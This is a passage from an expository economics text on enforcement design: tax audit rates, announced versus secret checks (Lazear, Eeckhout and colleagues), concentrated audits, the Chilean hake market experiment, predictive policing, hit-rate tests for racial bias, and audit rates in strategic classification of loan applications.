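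The result may not apply to other tasks either. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, a study of property tax in Senegal, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) consider algorithms a promising way to expand the tax base. They attribute the officials' weaker performance to limited knowledge rather than collusion.

All the evasion figures in the audit experiment measure detection. They don't show which method would make firms more honest, and it could be either one. Firms that understand a transparent score can learn to keep their returns from looking suspicious, whereas an inspector's judgement may be harder to predict. But firms may know which businesses inspectors tend to overlook. The algorithm would also deter less evasion if firms heard about the audits that never took place.

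The later tax returns of the audited firms could show specific deterrence, but not which method produced more general deterrence. Both methods were part of one national programme, so firms deciding what to report presumably faced a risk of selection by either. To compare general deterrence, the agency would have to use the two methods in different regions or industries, tell firms which one applied to them, and follow the returns of firms it did not audit.

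### Why people pay when audits are rare

The IRS audited less than 1% of returns a year in the period Plumley and colleagues studied. In the simple model, it takes an audit rate of 57% to deter cheating, yet most people paid most of what they owed. One could conclude that fear of getting caught has little effect on whether people pay.

The usual reply is that the audit rate greatly understates the risk of getting caught, because the tax agency also automatically compares returns with reports from employers and banks. Løyland and colleagues cite Kleven and colleagues (2011), who argue that these third-party reports, together with tax withheld from wages, make it almost impossible for wage earners to hide income. If the agency is almost certain to notice a missing wage, the chance of getting caught for omitting it is well above 57%, even without audits.

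The random audits fit this explanation well. The table shows how much income people understated in tax years 2006 to 2015, as a share of the correct amount, calculated from Plumley and colleagues' yearly averages.

| Type of income | Reports from third parties | Share understated |
|---|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | Extensive, with tax withheld | 0.2% |
| Pensions, interest, dividends and some benefits | Substantial | 3% |
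| Partnerships, capital gains and alimony | Some | 5% |
| Sole proprietors' income, rents and farm income | Little or none | 48% |

Differences in audit rates could not plausibly explain a gap between 0.2% and 48%. But people with different kinds of income may differ in other ways, and someone who wants to cheat may prefer to be self-employed. Third-party reports also protect only the lines of a return that they cover. In the random audit, auditors rejected deductions claimed by 20% of the Norwegians they examined. Most of these people were wage earners, who had little chance to hide their pay but could still claim expenses they were not entitled to.

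The bottom row also doesn't fit the simple model. With few third-party reports and an audit rate this low, people who cared only about money would hide nearly all of this income, yet auditors found that taxpayers had declared about half. The true share is probably lower, since auditors miss some income, but it is clearly not zero. Some of these people may be honest on principle, and others may overestimate the risk of an audit.

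Overestimating the audit rate would also help to explain general deterrence. Plumley and colleagues found that changes on the order of a rise from 0.5% to 1.5% affect what people report, though such a rise should make no difference to someone who would stop cheating only at an audit rate of 57%. Few taxpayers know the actual rate. They hear about audits from tax preparers, colleagues and the news, and may respond more to those accounts than to the rate itself.

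## Announced and secret checks on drivers and taxpayers

If people respond to what they hear about audits, an agency has to decide whether to keep its plans secret, so that everyone faces a small risk of being checked, or announce where it will check, so that some people face a large risk and the rest face none. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, worked out which policy prevents more violations, using police on a road as his main example.

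### Lazear's model

A road is Z miles long, and the police have G officers, each of whom can watch one mile. A driver gains V by speeding on a mile and pays a fine of K if an officer is watching it. If the officers choose their miles at random and keep them secret, the chance that one is watching any given mile is G/Z, so the expected fine for speeding on it is KG/Z. Because all the miles are alike, secret checks deter all speeding if KG/Z > V and none if KG/Z < V.

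If the police announce which miles they will watch, anyone who speeds there is certain to pay K. As long as V < K, drivers obey the limit on those G miles and speed on the other Z − G.

The same model describes a tax return with Z items, of which the agency can check G. Here V is the tax a person saves by cheating on one item, and K is what she pays if caught, including the tax itself. To keep her honest, the agency must check a share V/K of the items in secret, which is the same ratio as the deterrent audit rate t/(t + π) in the theory of income tax.

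Suppose a return has 100 items, the tax on each item (V) is 20, and the penalty for each violation caught (K) is 100. With 10 secret checks, the expected penalty on each item is only 10, so the taxpayer cheats on everything. The agency catches her on 10 items and collects 1,000. If it announces the 10 items instead, she reports those honestly and pays 200 in tax. This deters 10 violations, but the agency catches none. With 25 secret checks, the expected penalty on each item is 25, so she reports all 100 items honestly and pays 2,000. Announcing the 25 items would reduce that to 500, because she would cheat on the other 75.

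The budget matters because the 10 checks provide only 1,000 in total expected penalties, which the agency can spread across items however it likes. Deterring cheating on an item takes an expected penalty of a little over 20. If the agency spreads the total evenly over 100 items, each one gets 10, which is too little. Concentrating it on 10 items gives each one 100, about five times what is necessary.

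Lazear also considered a middle course, in which the agency names some of the items as open to checks and secretly chooses which of those to check. The California Highway Patrol did something like this on the July 4 weekend of 2004, when it announced it would look for drunk drivers along 250 miles of Interstate 80. In the example, the agency could name 49 items and secretly check 10 of them. The expected penalty for cheating on each would be 20.4, just enough to deter cheating on all 49.

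| Audit rule | Violations committed | Violations caught | Tax and fines collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 checks, all secret | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 10 checks, exact items announced | 90 | 0 | 200 |
| 10 secret checks among 49 named items | 51 | 0 | 980 |
| 25 checks, all secret | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 25 checks, exact items announced | 75 | 0 | 500 |

Lazear compared full secrecy with full announcement and concluded that an agency with few auditors must choose between deterring fraud and raising revenue. Naming 49 items nearly removes that conflict, since it raises 980, compared with 1,000. The conflict between deterring and catching violations remains, because once the agency has named the items it may check, every violation is on an item it has promised not to check, so it cannot catch any. An auditor who wants to catch violations needs to keep every item open to checks, while an auditor with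 a small budget who wants to prevent them does better to give up on some items and protect the rest.

### What the model assumes

Lazear takes the fine as given. If the agency in the example could raise the fine, K, above 200, its 10 secret checks would deter every violation, and it would have no reason to announce them. Concentration is therefore most useful where the law or public opinion rules out Becker's remedy, a heavier penalty. Lazear adds that higher stakes give people more reason to find out what the auditor will check, so a secret may be harder to keep when the fine is large.

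People also have to know how likely a check is. If an agency checked only 10 items out of 100 but taxpayers believed it checked 30, they would be honest on all 100. An agency that benefits from this mistake would do worse by publishing a list of the items it checks, because people would then know where they could cheat safely.

The assumption that all items are alike matters most. If they are alike, secret checks deter either every violation or none, but when gains from cheating vary, even a small expected penalty deters some violations. Suppose an agency can check 100 of 1,000 items, the fine is 100, and gains range from 0 to 200. (The proportions follow one of Lazear's examples.) Secret checks deter violations worth less than 10 on any item, while announced checks deter violations worth less than 100, but only on the 100 items named.

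| Gains from cheating | Deterred by secret checks | Deterred by announced checks |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly high | 2 or 3 | 25 |
| Evenly spread | 50 | 50 |
| Mostly low | 98 | 75 |

With the same budget and fine, either announced or secret checks can deter more people. Secret checks deter more when many people are only slightly tempted to break the rules, because a small risk of being caught is enough to stop them.

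### Random crackdowns

Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, reached a similar idea independently and looked for the best way to divide up the checks. They define a random crackdown as one in which the police publicly single out a group for heavier checks, even though its members are no more likely to offend than anyone else. This distinguishes crackdowns from searches based on predictions about individuals.

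They give an example with 100 citizens, of whom 50 would never commit a crime and 50 would do so unless they were certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people but can't tell the two types apart. If they check people at random, everyone faces a 50% chance of being checked, and all 50 potential criminals offend. If half of each type has brown eyes, and the police announce that they will check every brown-eyed person and nobody else, only the 25 blue-eyed potential criminals offend.

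The crackdown halves the number of crimes from 50 to 25 but catches none of the remaining criminals. Random checks would have caught 25 of the 50. Either way, 25 crimes go undetected. If a check comes in time to stop the harm, the two policies are equally good. If it comes afterwards, as a tax audit does, the crackdown is better because it prevents 25 crimes that random checks would only have punished.

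In the general model, a person who would gain x from a crime commits it if x is greater than pT, where p is the chance of a check and T is the penalty. Fewer people offend as p rises, and the best policy depends on how quickly crime falls at different values of p. If each increase in p reduces crime by less than the one before, the police should check everyone at the same rate. If crime drops steeply only at higher rates, they should check some people at a high rate and others at a low one. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that the police never need more than two rates. When the budget grows, the police should move more people into the high-rate group without changing either rate.

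Lazear's scheme never checks anyone outside the chosen group. Eeckhout and colleagues allow for such checks and show that ruling them out can lead to more crime. Even when the only aim is deterrence, a policy of concentrated checks may therefore need to include a small random chance of a check for everyone else, because a small risk is enough to stop some people.

The case for a crackdown is also stronger when the police lack time to process offenders rather than time to look for them. The people they check heavily commit few crimes, and they rarely check anyone else, so a crackdown requires less processing than checking everyone at the same rate.

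All of this depends on people staying in their group, as they must in the example because nobody can change eye colour. If violators can move freely to the unchecked group, they will, and the crackdown will prevent no violations.

### Speed checks in Belgium

Eeckhout and colleagues tested their theory on police records from the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders for 2000 to 2003, which cover about 6.5 million cars. The police had two radar machines and a yearly limit on the number of tickets they could issue. They announced some of their checks in newspapers, on the radio, online, and in shops and restaurants. In each announcement, they gave a six-hour period and a stretch of highway about 30 to 40 kilometres long, but not the direction of traffic, the exact spot or how long the machine would be out. They usually hid the machine.

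This is closer to Lazear's middle course than to announcing exact locations. The machine was typically out for about half of the six hours and covered one of the two directions, so a driver on an announced stretch had roughly a one in four chance of passing it.

The police set the schedule at least a month ahead and rotated it fairly mechanically, so announced and ordinary periods should have been similar apart from the checks. Eeckhout and colleagues compared how many drivers went fast enough to get a ticket in the two kinds of period. They used three statistical models, two of which adjust for traffic, holidays, season and similar factors.

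| Highway | Chance of a check, ordinary period | Chance of a check, announced period | Drivers speeding, ordinary period | Reduction in speeding when announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A10 | 0.8% | 20% | about 3% | 5.0–15.5% |
| A14 | 1.7% | 24% | about 5% | 8.0–18.7% |

On a third, shorter highway, the R4, the reduction was between 1.9% and 8.6%.

These effects are real but small. On the A10, the chance of a check rose about 24-fold, but at least five out of six speeders kept speeding. Some may not have heard the announcement, and others may have found a one in four chance of a fine acceptable. Because so many kept speeding, the announced checks also caught many people. On the A10, the police expected to ticket about 0.5% of cars in announced periods, compared with 0.03% in ordinary ones, and in 2002 announced checks produced 71% of all tickets. Announced checks catch nobody, as in Lazear's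 example, only when the threat deters everyone who hears it.

Between 2000 and 2002, after a reorganisation, the number of tickets the police could issue more than doubled. As the theory predicts, they used the extra capacity to extend the crackdown to more drivers and did not make it more intense. The number of announced checks rose from 66 to 337 a year, while a driver's chance of meeting the machine during one of them stayed at about a quarter.

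But the data can't show whether crackdowns prevented more speeding than the same effort spread evenly would have. The answer depends on how drivers respond to rates of checking between 2% and 20%, which the police almost never used. Eeckhout and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test the shape of this response directly. They also tested whether crackdowns yielded more tickets per driver, but they call this test weak because only an enormous deterrent effect could have made it fail.

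Drivers had little opportunity to speed on other roads or at other times instead. The alternative to the highway was country roads with traffic lights and limits of 50 to 90 kilometres an hour. A driver planning to travel in the middle of an announced period would have had to shift the trip by three hours to avoid it, whereas slowing down by 20 kilometres an hour would have added about three minutes.

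Eeckhout and colleagues also asked whether the police should run more announced checks. They estimate that issuing another 10,000 tickets through these checks would deter about 4,000 drivers from speeding and save about 0.0008 lives, or one life for every 12 million tickets. The cost would be about $5,670, mostly for processing. That spending is justified if a life is worth at least $6.8 million, which is within the range economists commonly use, so they conclude that the level of enforcement was close to efficient. The estimate of 4,000 is a rough average of results ranging from under 800 to over 10,000, depending on the highway and the statistical model.

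### Concentrated audits of cash businesses

In tax, the legal scholar Osofsky (2014) argues in *Concentrated Enforcement* for announced crackdowns on businesses that deal in cash. Few third parties report these businesses' income, so the IRS can't check it with the automatic matching that deters wage earners from underreporting. The IRS relies heavily on a secret formula, the DIF score, which ranks returns by how much an audit is likely to change the tax due. Osofsky calls this kind of targeting a "worst-first" method.

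Osofsky accepts that the score is good at finding money. Early evaluations showed that it raised far more per audit than random selection. But she argues that it may do less to make people comply. If auditors pick the returns that stand out, business owners are fairly safe as long as they cheat no more than their competitors, so they can hide a great deal where nearly everyone else does. Osofsky cites laboratory experiments by James Alm and Michael McKee that examined how people who can talk to each other may make such a method less effective by keeping compliance low together. She suspects that owners of cash businesses don't need to talk, because each knows how hard it is for auditors to find cash and can assume that the others are cheating.

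Her alternative is to divide a sector with widespread cheating into smaller groups and audit one group intensively at a time. The agency announces when it will start auditing a group but not when it will stop, and then moves on to the next group. It concentrates on the chosen group even if auditing bigger cheats elsewhere would find more money.

The economic argument is the same as Lazear's. At the normal US penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, a figure Osofsky quotes, an audit rate of about 83% is enough to deter evasion, so 20 audits could keep a group of 24 businesses honest.

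Osofsky adds several psychological reasons to expect more than this. People may overestimate a risk they have recently heard about, or dislike not knowing whether a project is still running. Owners who see their competitors start to pay may begin to see paying as normal. And when fewer people in a group cheat, the agency can focus on those who still do. She also points to policing, where many studies have found that concentrating patrols on small "hot spots" reduces crime there, and some have found reductions nearby. That evidence supports concentrating enforcement but not choosing targets arbitrarily, because the police pick hot spots for their high crime.

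She discusses four objections:

- Auditors find it hard to uncover cash income even when they look.
- Compliance may decay once the auditors leave.
- Some owners may become more entrenched in evasion.
- A group that feels singled out may turn against the agency.

The most serious problem seems to be the difficulty of finding cash. At a 20% penalty, even a certain audit won't deter owners if auditors find hidden income less than 83% of the time. The plan would then need heavier penalties or better methods of investigation. The decay of deterrence also matters, because the agency visits each group only occasionally. Hiding the end of a project should slow the decay, but owners will eventually notice that nobody they know has been audited lately.

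Osofsky treats the question as empirical and recommends a trial. A fair trial would have to measure what all businesses in the sector pay in tax, including those outside the current project.

### Inspections that violators can prepare for

Lazear assumed that a check always reveals a violation, even when the violator knows it is coming. A field experiment in Chile shows what can happen when that is not true. The government bans the fishing and sale of hake, a threatened fish, every September, when it reproduces. In the randomised trial described in *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022), officials visited markets and penalised vendors who broke the ban. Some markets received visits on a predictable schedule and others on an unpredictable one, and the frequency of visits also varied at random. To find out whether vendors were still selling hake, the researchers sent trained shoppers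 who posed as ordinary customers and tried to buy it.

Sales fell about twice as much in markets with enforcement as in markets without it, but many vendors adapted. Some took the hake off display and sold it to customers who asked. Others put it on ice and claimed it had been caught in August, before the ban. The officials' own records would have overstated their success, because inspectors couldn't record hidden fish they didn't find.

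Visits on a predictable schedule were relatively ineffective. More frequent visits backfired, though the researchers had hoped they would stop vendors from shifting sales to other days or nearby markets. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak argue that vendors learn something about how inspectors work from each visit, so frequent visits helped them find ways around the rules faster. Sales fell substantially where visits were unpredictable and less frequent, even counting the hidden and iced fish.

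An announced check can fail to deter people who can prepare for it, as the figures from Lazear's example show. If a taxpayer who knows an audit is coming can hide the evidence so well that the auditor finds it only 15% of the time, her expected penalty is 15. She gains 20 by cheating, so she cheats even though the audit is certain. Surprise audits that always find the evidence would deter her if the chance of an audit were above 20%.

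The Belgian police avoided much of this problem by announcing a stretch of road and a period of time while hiding the machine. Drivers knew that the risk of being caught had risen, but their only easy way to prepare was to slow down, whereas the Chilean vendors could move fish out of sight. An announcement is more likely to deter when obeying the rule is the easiest response.

The experiment covers one product and one month-long ban, so more frequent checks may not backfire elsewhere, particularly where violations are hard to conceal. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also tested a campaign that told consumers about the ban and the damage done by overfishing. It reduced illegal sales almost as much as enforcement did, without checking anyone. Vendors who hide hake from inspectors still have to let customers know they are selling it.

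## Police searches guided by predictions

Police departments are often held accountable for arrests as well as crime rates, and some use software to predict who is likely to offend. Between 2012 and 2020, for example, the Chicago Police Department kept a "strategic subjects list" of people it considered likely to be involved in gun violence. In *Predictive Policing*, Ichihashi (2022) studies how crime changes when police who want to catch offenders learn more about the people they might search.

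### Why every group ends up with the same crime rate

Citizens in Ichihashi's model differ only in how much they can earn legally, an amount x between 0 and 1. Someone who commits a crime gets 1 if the police don't search him and loses L if they do. If the police search him with probability σ, crime brings him (1 − σ) − σL on average, so he obeys the law when

σ ≥ (1 − x)/(1 + L)

This is the deterrent audit rate from the tax models, t/(t + π), with t replaced by the gain from crime, 1 − x, and π by the loss from getting caught, x + L. High earners are the easiest to deter because they gain the least from crime.

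The police want to catch as many offenders as possible but can search only a share S of citizens. They have a signal that sorts citizens into groups, and each citizen knows his own group. The police choose whom to search at the same time as citizens choose whether to offend, so the police cannot commit to a rule first. Ichihashi looks for an equilibrium, in which neither side could gain by changing its behaviour.

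In equilibrium, all groups must have the same crime rate. If one group had a lower rate than another, searches of its members would be less likely to succeed, so the police would stop searching them. Everyone in the group would then offend, and its crime rate could not be the lower one. A trait therefore no longer predicts crime once the police use it for that purpose, but they can still use it to judge how tempted people are to offend, and so how many searches it takes to deter them.

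A search is therefore equally likely to succeed in any group, and the number of catches equals the number of searches multiplied by the crime rate.

### An example with 300 searches

In Ichihashi's main example, S is 0.3, L is 0.5, and legal earnings are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 1,000 citizens, the police can make 300 searches.

If the police know nothing about individuals, everyone faces a 30% chance of a search. Citizens offend if x is below 1 − 0.3 × 1.5, or 0.55. That makes 550 crimes, and the police catch 165 of the offenders.

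Now suppose the police learn from a signal whether a person's x is below 0.5 (high risk) or above it (low risk). If they kept searching 30% of each group, every search of a high-risk person would find a crime, but only 10% of searches of low-risk people would. So they move about 83 searches from the low-risk group to the high-risk group, which raises the high-risk search rate to 47% and lowers the low-risk rate to 13%. Both groups then have a crime rate of 60%.

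The move deters 200 high-risk people, but 250 low-risk people start to offend. The net loss occurs because searches deter no one in the high-risk group until the rate there exceeds 33%. The rate starts at 30%, so the first 17 or so extra searches deter no one in that group, while each search taken from the low-risk group had been deterring three people.

With full information, the police know each person's x. Deterring everyone would take an average search rate of one third, or about 334 searches. Since the police have only 300, some people will offend for certain, and the police know who they are. A search of one of them is sure to succeed, so the police won't search anyone who might be innocent. But people who face no search offend too, so all 1,000 citizens offend and the police catch 300.

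In one version of this equilibrium, the police search the 684 people with the lowest legal earnings just often enough to make crime and honesty equally attractive to them, and those people offend anyway. The police never search the other 316, whom they could have deterred with the fewest searches.

| What the police know | Crimes | Catches |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about individuals | 550 | 165 |
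| Whether each person is high or low risk | 600 | 180 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 300 |
| The best partial information | 100 | 30 |

If police reported only how many people they caught, they would seem to do best when they have full information and deter nobody, and worst when they deter 90% of citizens.

The full-information result is best read as a limiting case. The same police would deter everyone with 34 more searches. Real predictions are too imprecise to produce such a sudden jump, but the two-group signal shows that even crude information can increase crime.

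### Hiding the people most likely to offend

The best partial information in the table works like a risk score that is usually true. Each of the 900 citizens with x above 0.1 gets a score equal to his x. The other 100 citizens, who are the most tempted, each get a score drawn at random from the same range. When the police see a score of 0.7, it has a 90% chance of being true and a 10% chance of belonging to one of the 100.

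The police search 20% of the people with a score of 0.7 and 40% of those with a score of 0.4. These rates are just high enough to deter people whose scores are true. The 100 offend whatever their scores, because even the highest search rate, 60%, is too low to deter them. The crime rate is therefore 10% at every score, so the police cannot catch more people by searching differently.

If the police could identify the 100, they would search only them, and the other 900 would start to offend. Hiding the 100 among the rest gives the police a reason to search people who will turn out to be innocent. The true scores also prevent waste, because the police can use them to work out how many searches each of the 900 requires.

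Predictive policing usually aims to do the opposite, by identifying the people or places with the highest risk. Ichihashi considers a signal that reveals the exact x of the most tempted 20% and nothing about the others. The police spend 120 of their 300 searches on those 200 people, and the crime rate is 58%, compared with 55% when the police have no signal.

The best signal also reveals less when the police can make fewer searches. With 200 searches instead of 300, the signal would have to hide 400 people, and 400 would offend. Ichihashi contrasts this result with a police chief's claim that predictive policing is the "perfect tool" for departments with shrinking budgets.

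However, the 900 people whom the scheme deters are indifferent between crime and honesty, so they could just as well offend. In a later version of the model, presented in *Privacy, Transparency, and Policing* (Ichihashi, 2023), the same signal is also compatible with everyone offending. A slightly different signal removes that possibility and keeps crime almost as low. Ichihashi concedes that the best signal may be too complicated to use in practice.

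Both versions assume that the data are accurate. In *Predictive Enforcement*, Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2024) drop that assumption and study police who gather most of their data in the places they already target. If the police ignore this bias, they may over-police neighbourhoods with a history of high crime, and in some cases do no better than they would without data. But when Che and colleagues let people decide whether to offend, they find that using data efficiently deters more crime. More information therefore doesn't always reduce deterrence, and the effect depends on how the police use it.

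### Police who can commit, or who care about crime

If the police could announce a search rule and keep to it, full information would help them. In the example, they would ignore the 51 most tempted people and search everyone else just often enough to deter them. Crime would fall to about 5%, lower than under the best partial information. The police would catch nobody, because they would search only people who obey the law.

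Such a rule would be hard to keep, because the police would know exactly which 51 people were offending and would have to leave them alone while carrying out 300 searches of innocent people. A tax agency that has promised to audit honest returns faces the same temptation to break its promise. If the police cared only about catches, they would also abandon the crackdown on brown-eyed citizens that Eeckhout and colleagues describe, since all the remaining offenders have blue eyes.

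Ichihashi argues that officers have a good deal of discretion, so they might not follow the rule even if a police chief ordered them to. One study of the Los Angeles police found that officers decided for themselves how long to stay in areas that an algorithm had marked as high-risk.

Police may fail to deter crime even if they value preventing a crime more than catching an offender, as Ichihashi assumes in the 2023 version. If they can gather data secretly, everyone still offends. Citizens can't react to data they don't know about, so secret data can't reduce crime, but it can help the police catch more offenders. The police therefore have an incentive to find out who will offend and search only those people. Citizens expect this, so those who would otherwise have been honest also offend.

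If citizens can see what the police know about them, the police voluntarily choose the best partial information, giving up some knowledge to deter more crime. In equilibrium, the police catch a fixed share of crimes, so if they can search 30% of citizens, preventing ten crimes reduces their catches by only three.

Under this remedy, the police commit to what they will know instead of whom they will search, which outsiders may find easier to check. But watching the police at work might not be enough, because in Ichihashi's model they can use the same signal and the same search rates whether their data collection is public or secret. Crime can be at its lowest when the collection is public and at its highest when it is secret.

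A bigger budget doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. If the police can pay for extra searches, collecting data secretly can lead to both more searches and more crime than collecting it publicly, because each search is more likely to succeed when crime is high.

### When equal search rates reduce crime

If the two groups in Ichihashi's example were races, a law requiring the police to search both at the same rate would reduce crime from 60% to 55%. In *Racial Profiling, Fairness, and Effectiveness of Policing*, Persico (2002) had already derived exact conditions under which such a requirement reduces crime. He defined fair policing as searching both groups with the same intensity.

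The effect of moving searches to the group that the police search less depends on how strongly each group responds to a change in the risk of a search. The move will reduce crime if more people in that group than in the other are close to giving up crime. Persico expresses this as a condition on how the two groups' legal earnings compare at each percentile.

Nobody can observe what criminals would have earned legally, but *Racial Fairness and Effectiveness of Policing*, an earlier version of the paper, gives conditions under which reported incomes can be used instead. According to *Crime Minimization and Racial Bias* (Dominitz and Knowles, 2005), Persico's income data suggest that the group with the higher search rate also responds more strongly. If so, a small step towards equal search rates would increase crime.

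However, the effect of moving a few searches may not predict the effect of moving many. In Ichihashi's example, moving the first 66 or so searches back to the low-risk group leaves total crime unchanged, and the whole benefit of equal rates comes from moving the last 17.

Ichihashi finds that fairness and low crime generally conflict when the police have the best partial information. A group with lower legal incomes faces more searches on average, even if the police cannot see who belongs to it. This is also true among people who commit no crime.

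### What equal hit rates show

The argument that all groups end up with the same crime rate is also the basis of a test for prejudice. *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (Knowles, Persico and Todd, 1999) applied this test to nearly 1,600 searches by the Maryland State Police on a stretch of Interstate 95 between 1995 and 1999. About 63% of the searches were of Black drivers, who had made up 18% of motorists on the road in an earlier count.

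Unprejudiced police who want to find drugs will search one group more heavily than another only while searches of that group are more likely to find them, so hit rates should end up equal. Police prejudiced against a group will keep searching it past that point, and its hit rate will be lower. Knowles and colleagues report that the Maryland police found drugs in 34% of searches of Black drivers and 32% of searches of white drivers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rate for Hispanic drivers was 11%, which suggests prejudice against them, though it comes from only 97 searches.

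Unlike a simple comparison of search rates, the test requires no data on who was on the road or what made an officer suspicious.

Lawyers for the American Civil Liberties Union drew the opposite conclusion from similar statewide figures, 28.4% for Black drivers and 28.8% for white drivers. They argued that because Black drivers were no more likely to be carrying drugs, the police did not need to search them more often. Knowles and colleagues would reply that the rates may be equal only because the extra searches deter some Black drivers from carrying drugs.

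That reply defends the test for prejudice, but an August 1999 draft by Knowles and colleagues also made a claim that is harder to defend, that unprejudiced police search efficiently, with deterrence as the benefit. Overlawyered's *Racial Profiling* (2004), a blog post about a paper the blogger wrote with Michael Alexeev, argues that comparing hit rates reveals essentially nothing about whether racial profiling is efficient.

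Ichihashi's example supports the critics. When the police search 30% of each group, the hit rates are 100% and 10%, and the crime rate is 55%. An adviser who looked only at hit rates would recommend moving searches to the high-risk group until the hit rates were equal, but that would raise the crime rate to 60%. By December 1999, Knowles and colleagues themselves had added that colour-blind searches may sometimes be more effective against drugs.

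Dominitz and Knowles explain why the two aims require different comparisons. Police who want to minimise crime should compare how many people one more search would deter in each group. The hit rate shows how many people are offending, but not how many of them would stop if police searched slightly more.

They find that hit rates can reveal prejudice in some cases even if the police aim to minimise crime. If the more heavily searched group responds less to searches than the other group, unprejudiced police would not search it so much that its hit rate fell below the other's. The same holds for police who want to minimise unpunished crime. In Missouri in 2001, hit rates were 22% for white drivers, 15% for Black drivers and 11% for Hispanic drivers. To treat these gaps as evidence of prejudice, one must assume either that the police were maximising catches or that the minority groups responded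 less to searches.

Equal hit rates don't establish whether police are prejudiced, either. Dharmapala, in a follow-up also titled *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, accounts for the many potential offenders police never see and for differences in the severity of offences. With these allowances, the Maryland data are consistent both with prejudice against Black men and with no prejudice.

Much of the dispute depends on what the police are trying to do. *Do Police Maximize Arrests or Minimize Crime?* (Stashko 2023) finds that data from US cities fit a model in which officers maximise arrests, but not one in which they minimise crime. This supports the assumption behind the hit-rate test but weakens the claim that equal hit rates indicate effective deterrence, since police who maximise arrests may allow more crime.

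All these models also assume that people respond to the risk of a search. *Do Cops Know Who to Stop?* examines what happened in 2020, when police stops fell sharply at the start of the pandemic and again after the killing of George Floyd. Hit rates generally rose, as expected if officers gave up their least promising stops first. But the study also found evidence that stops do not reduce crime, at least in the short run. If that is true in general, police would lose little deterrence by focusing on catching offenders. However, a drop in stops could take time to affect crime, because people must first notice the change.

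## Checking claims in loan and benefit applications

A lender that checks loan applications has good reason to value both deterrence and detection. It avoids a bad loan if an applicant decides not to invent a salary, or if she invents one and the lender finds out before paying. An outcome objective counts both as successes. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) solve the same audit problem under a deterrence objective and an outcome objective, so any difference between the answers comes from the objective alone.

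### What an applicant gains by faking

In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, a lender adds up an applicant's weighted features and accepts everyone whose score reaches a threshold. An applicant who falls short can improve honestly, for example by earning a qualification, or she can fake a feature, such as the size of her savings. Faking changes her score but not how likely she is to repay. In most earlier work on such problems, the lender's only defence was to put less weight on features that people can fake. That hurts honest applicants whose savings do show that they are likely to repay. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti let the lender check features as well. The lender announces in advance how often it will check each feature and what will happen to people it catches.

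Write D for what an applicant gains by faking a feature. If she could afford to qualify honestly, D is what she saves by faking instead. If she couldn't, D is the value of the loan minus the cost of the fake. Write Δ for the difference between being accepted and being caught, which includes the lost loan and any penalty on top. Checking the feature at rate p deters her when

pΔ ≥ D

This is the deterrent audit rate t/(t + π) from the income tax models, with D as the tax saved and Δ as the tax plus the penalty.

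In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's example, a loan is worth 1 to the applicant and getting caught is worth −1, so Δ is 2. Earning a qualification costs her 0.6 and inventing savings costs 0.2, which makes D 0.4. If the lender checks savings 5% of the time, her expected penalty is 0.1, which is less than D, so she fakes. Checking 20% of the time would be just enough to make her earn the qualification instead. For someone who has no honest way to qualify, D is 0.8, and the lender has to check 40% of the time to make her give up on the loan.

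The lender partly creates the gains from inventing savings. When it puts more weight on savings, an applicant can reach the threshold by inventing a smaller amount, and she gains more by doing so.

### The best audit rate under each objective

Applicants differ in how much they gain by faking. Let m(d) be the density of would-be fakers with gain d, and let M be the share of would-be fakers who still fake at audit rate p because their gain exceeds pΔ. Let C(p) be the cost of checking at rate p, including any harm to honest applicants, and let C′(p) be its derivative. Suppose each bad loan avoided is worth 1.

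Under the deterrence objective, the lender should raise p until the value of the people whom a slightly higher rate would deter equals the extra cost:

Δm(pΔ) = C′(p)

Under the outcome objective, the condition becomes

(1 − p)Δm(pΔ) + M = C′(p)

The new term, M, is the benefit of catching more of the people who still fake, which is a reason for more checks. But the factor (1 − p) is a reason for fewer, because the lender would have caught a share p of the newly deterred people anyway, so deterring them adds less than it did before.

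Suppose gains range from 0 to 1 with density 2(1 − d), so small gains are more common than large ones. Let Δ be 1 and let checking at rate p cost cp. The share who still fake is (1 − p)². The deterrence condition is 2(1 − p) = c, which gives a best rate of 1 − c/2. The outcome condition simplifies to 3(1 − p)² = c, which gives a best rate of 1 − √(c/3).

With 1,000 would-be fakers, raising the audit rate by one percentage point costs as much as the lender saves by avoiding 16 bad loans if c is 1.6, or 6 if c is 0.6. The table also includes a lender that counts only the people it catches, like the police in Ichihashi's model.

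| Cost, c | What the lender counts | Best audit rate | People deterred | Fakers caught | Fakers who get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Deterrence | 20% | 360 | 128 | 512 |
| 1.6 | Deterrence and catches | 27% | 467 | 144 | 389 |
| 1.6 | Catches only | 0% | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.6 | Deterrence | 70% | 910 | 63 | 27 |
| 0.6 | Deterrence and catches | 55% | 800 | 111 | 89 |
| 0.6 | Catches only | 11% | 206 | 86 | 708 |

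A lender that gives itself credit for catching false claims should check more often than one that doesn't when checks are expensive, and less often when they are cheap. Both should check at a rate of one third when the cost, c, is 4/3.

At a checking rate of 20%, 640 people still fake. Checking one percentage point more would catch about 6.4 more of them, but it would also deter 16 people, about 3.2 of whom the lender would have caught. Total catches rise, so crediting catches is a reason to check more. At a checking rate of 70%, only 90 people still fake. One more point would catch 0.9 more of them and deter 6 people, of whom the lender would have caught 4.2. Total catches fall, so crediting catches is a reason to check less.

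The rates cross at one third because the lender catches the most people at that rate, about 148 of the 1,000. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove the general version: crediting catches raises the best rate only if more checks would still produce more catches at the deterrence optimum, which means M is at least pΔm(pΔ). They find that neither an increase nor a decrease is typical. Giving a catch half credit instead of full credit would shift the best rate in the same direction, but by less.

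A lender with the outcome objective considers a person who never fakes as good a result as a faker it catches, while a lender that counts only catches gains nothing from deterrence. If checks were free, the first lender would check everyone, and nobody would fake. The second would check only one third of applicants and leave 444 people faking, because checking more would deter so many that it would catch fewer fakers. A third kind of auditor wants the best chance of catching any given faker, however few there are, and would always prefer a higher rate of checking.

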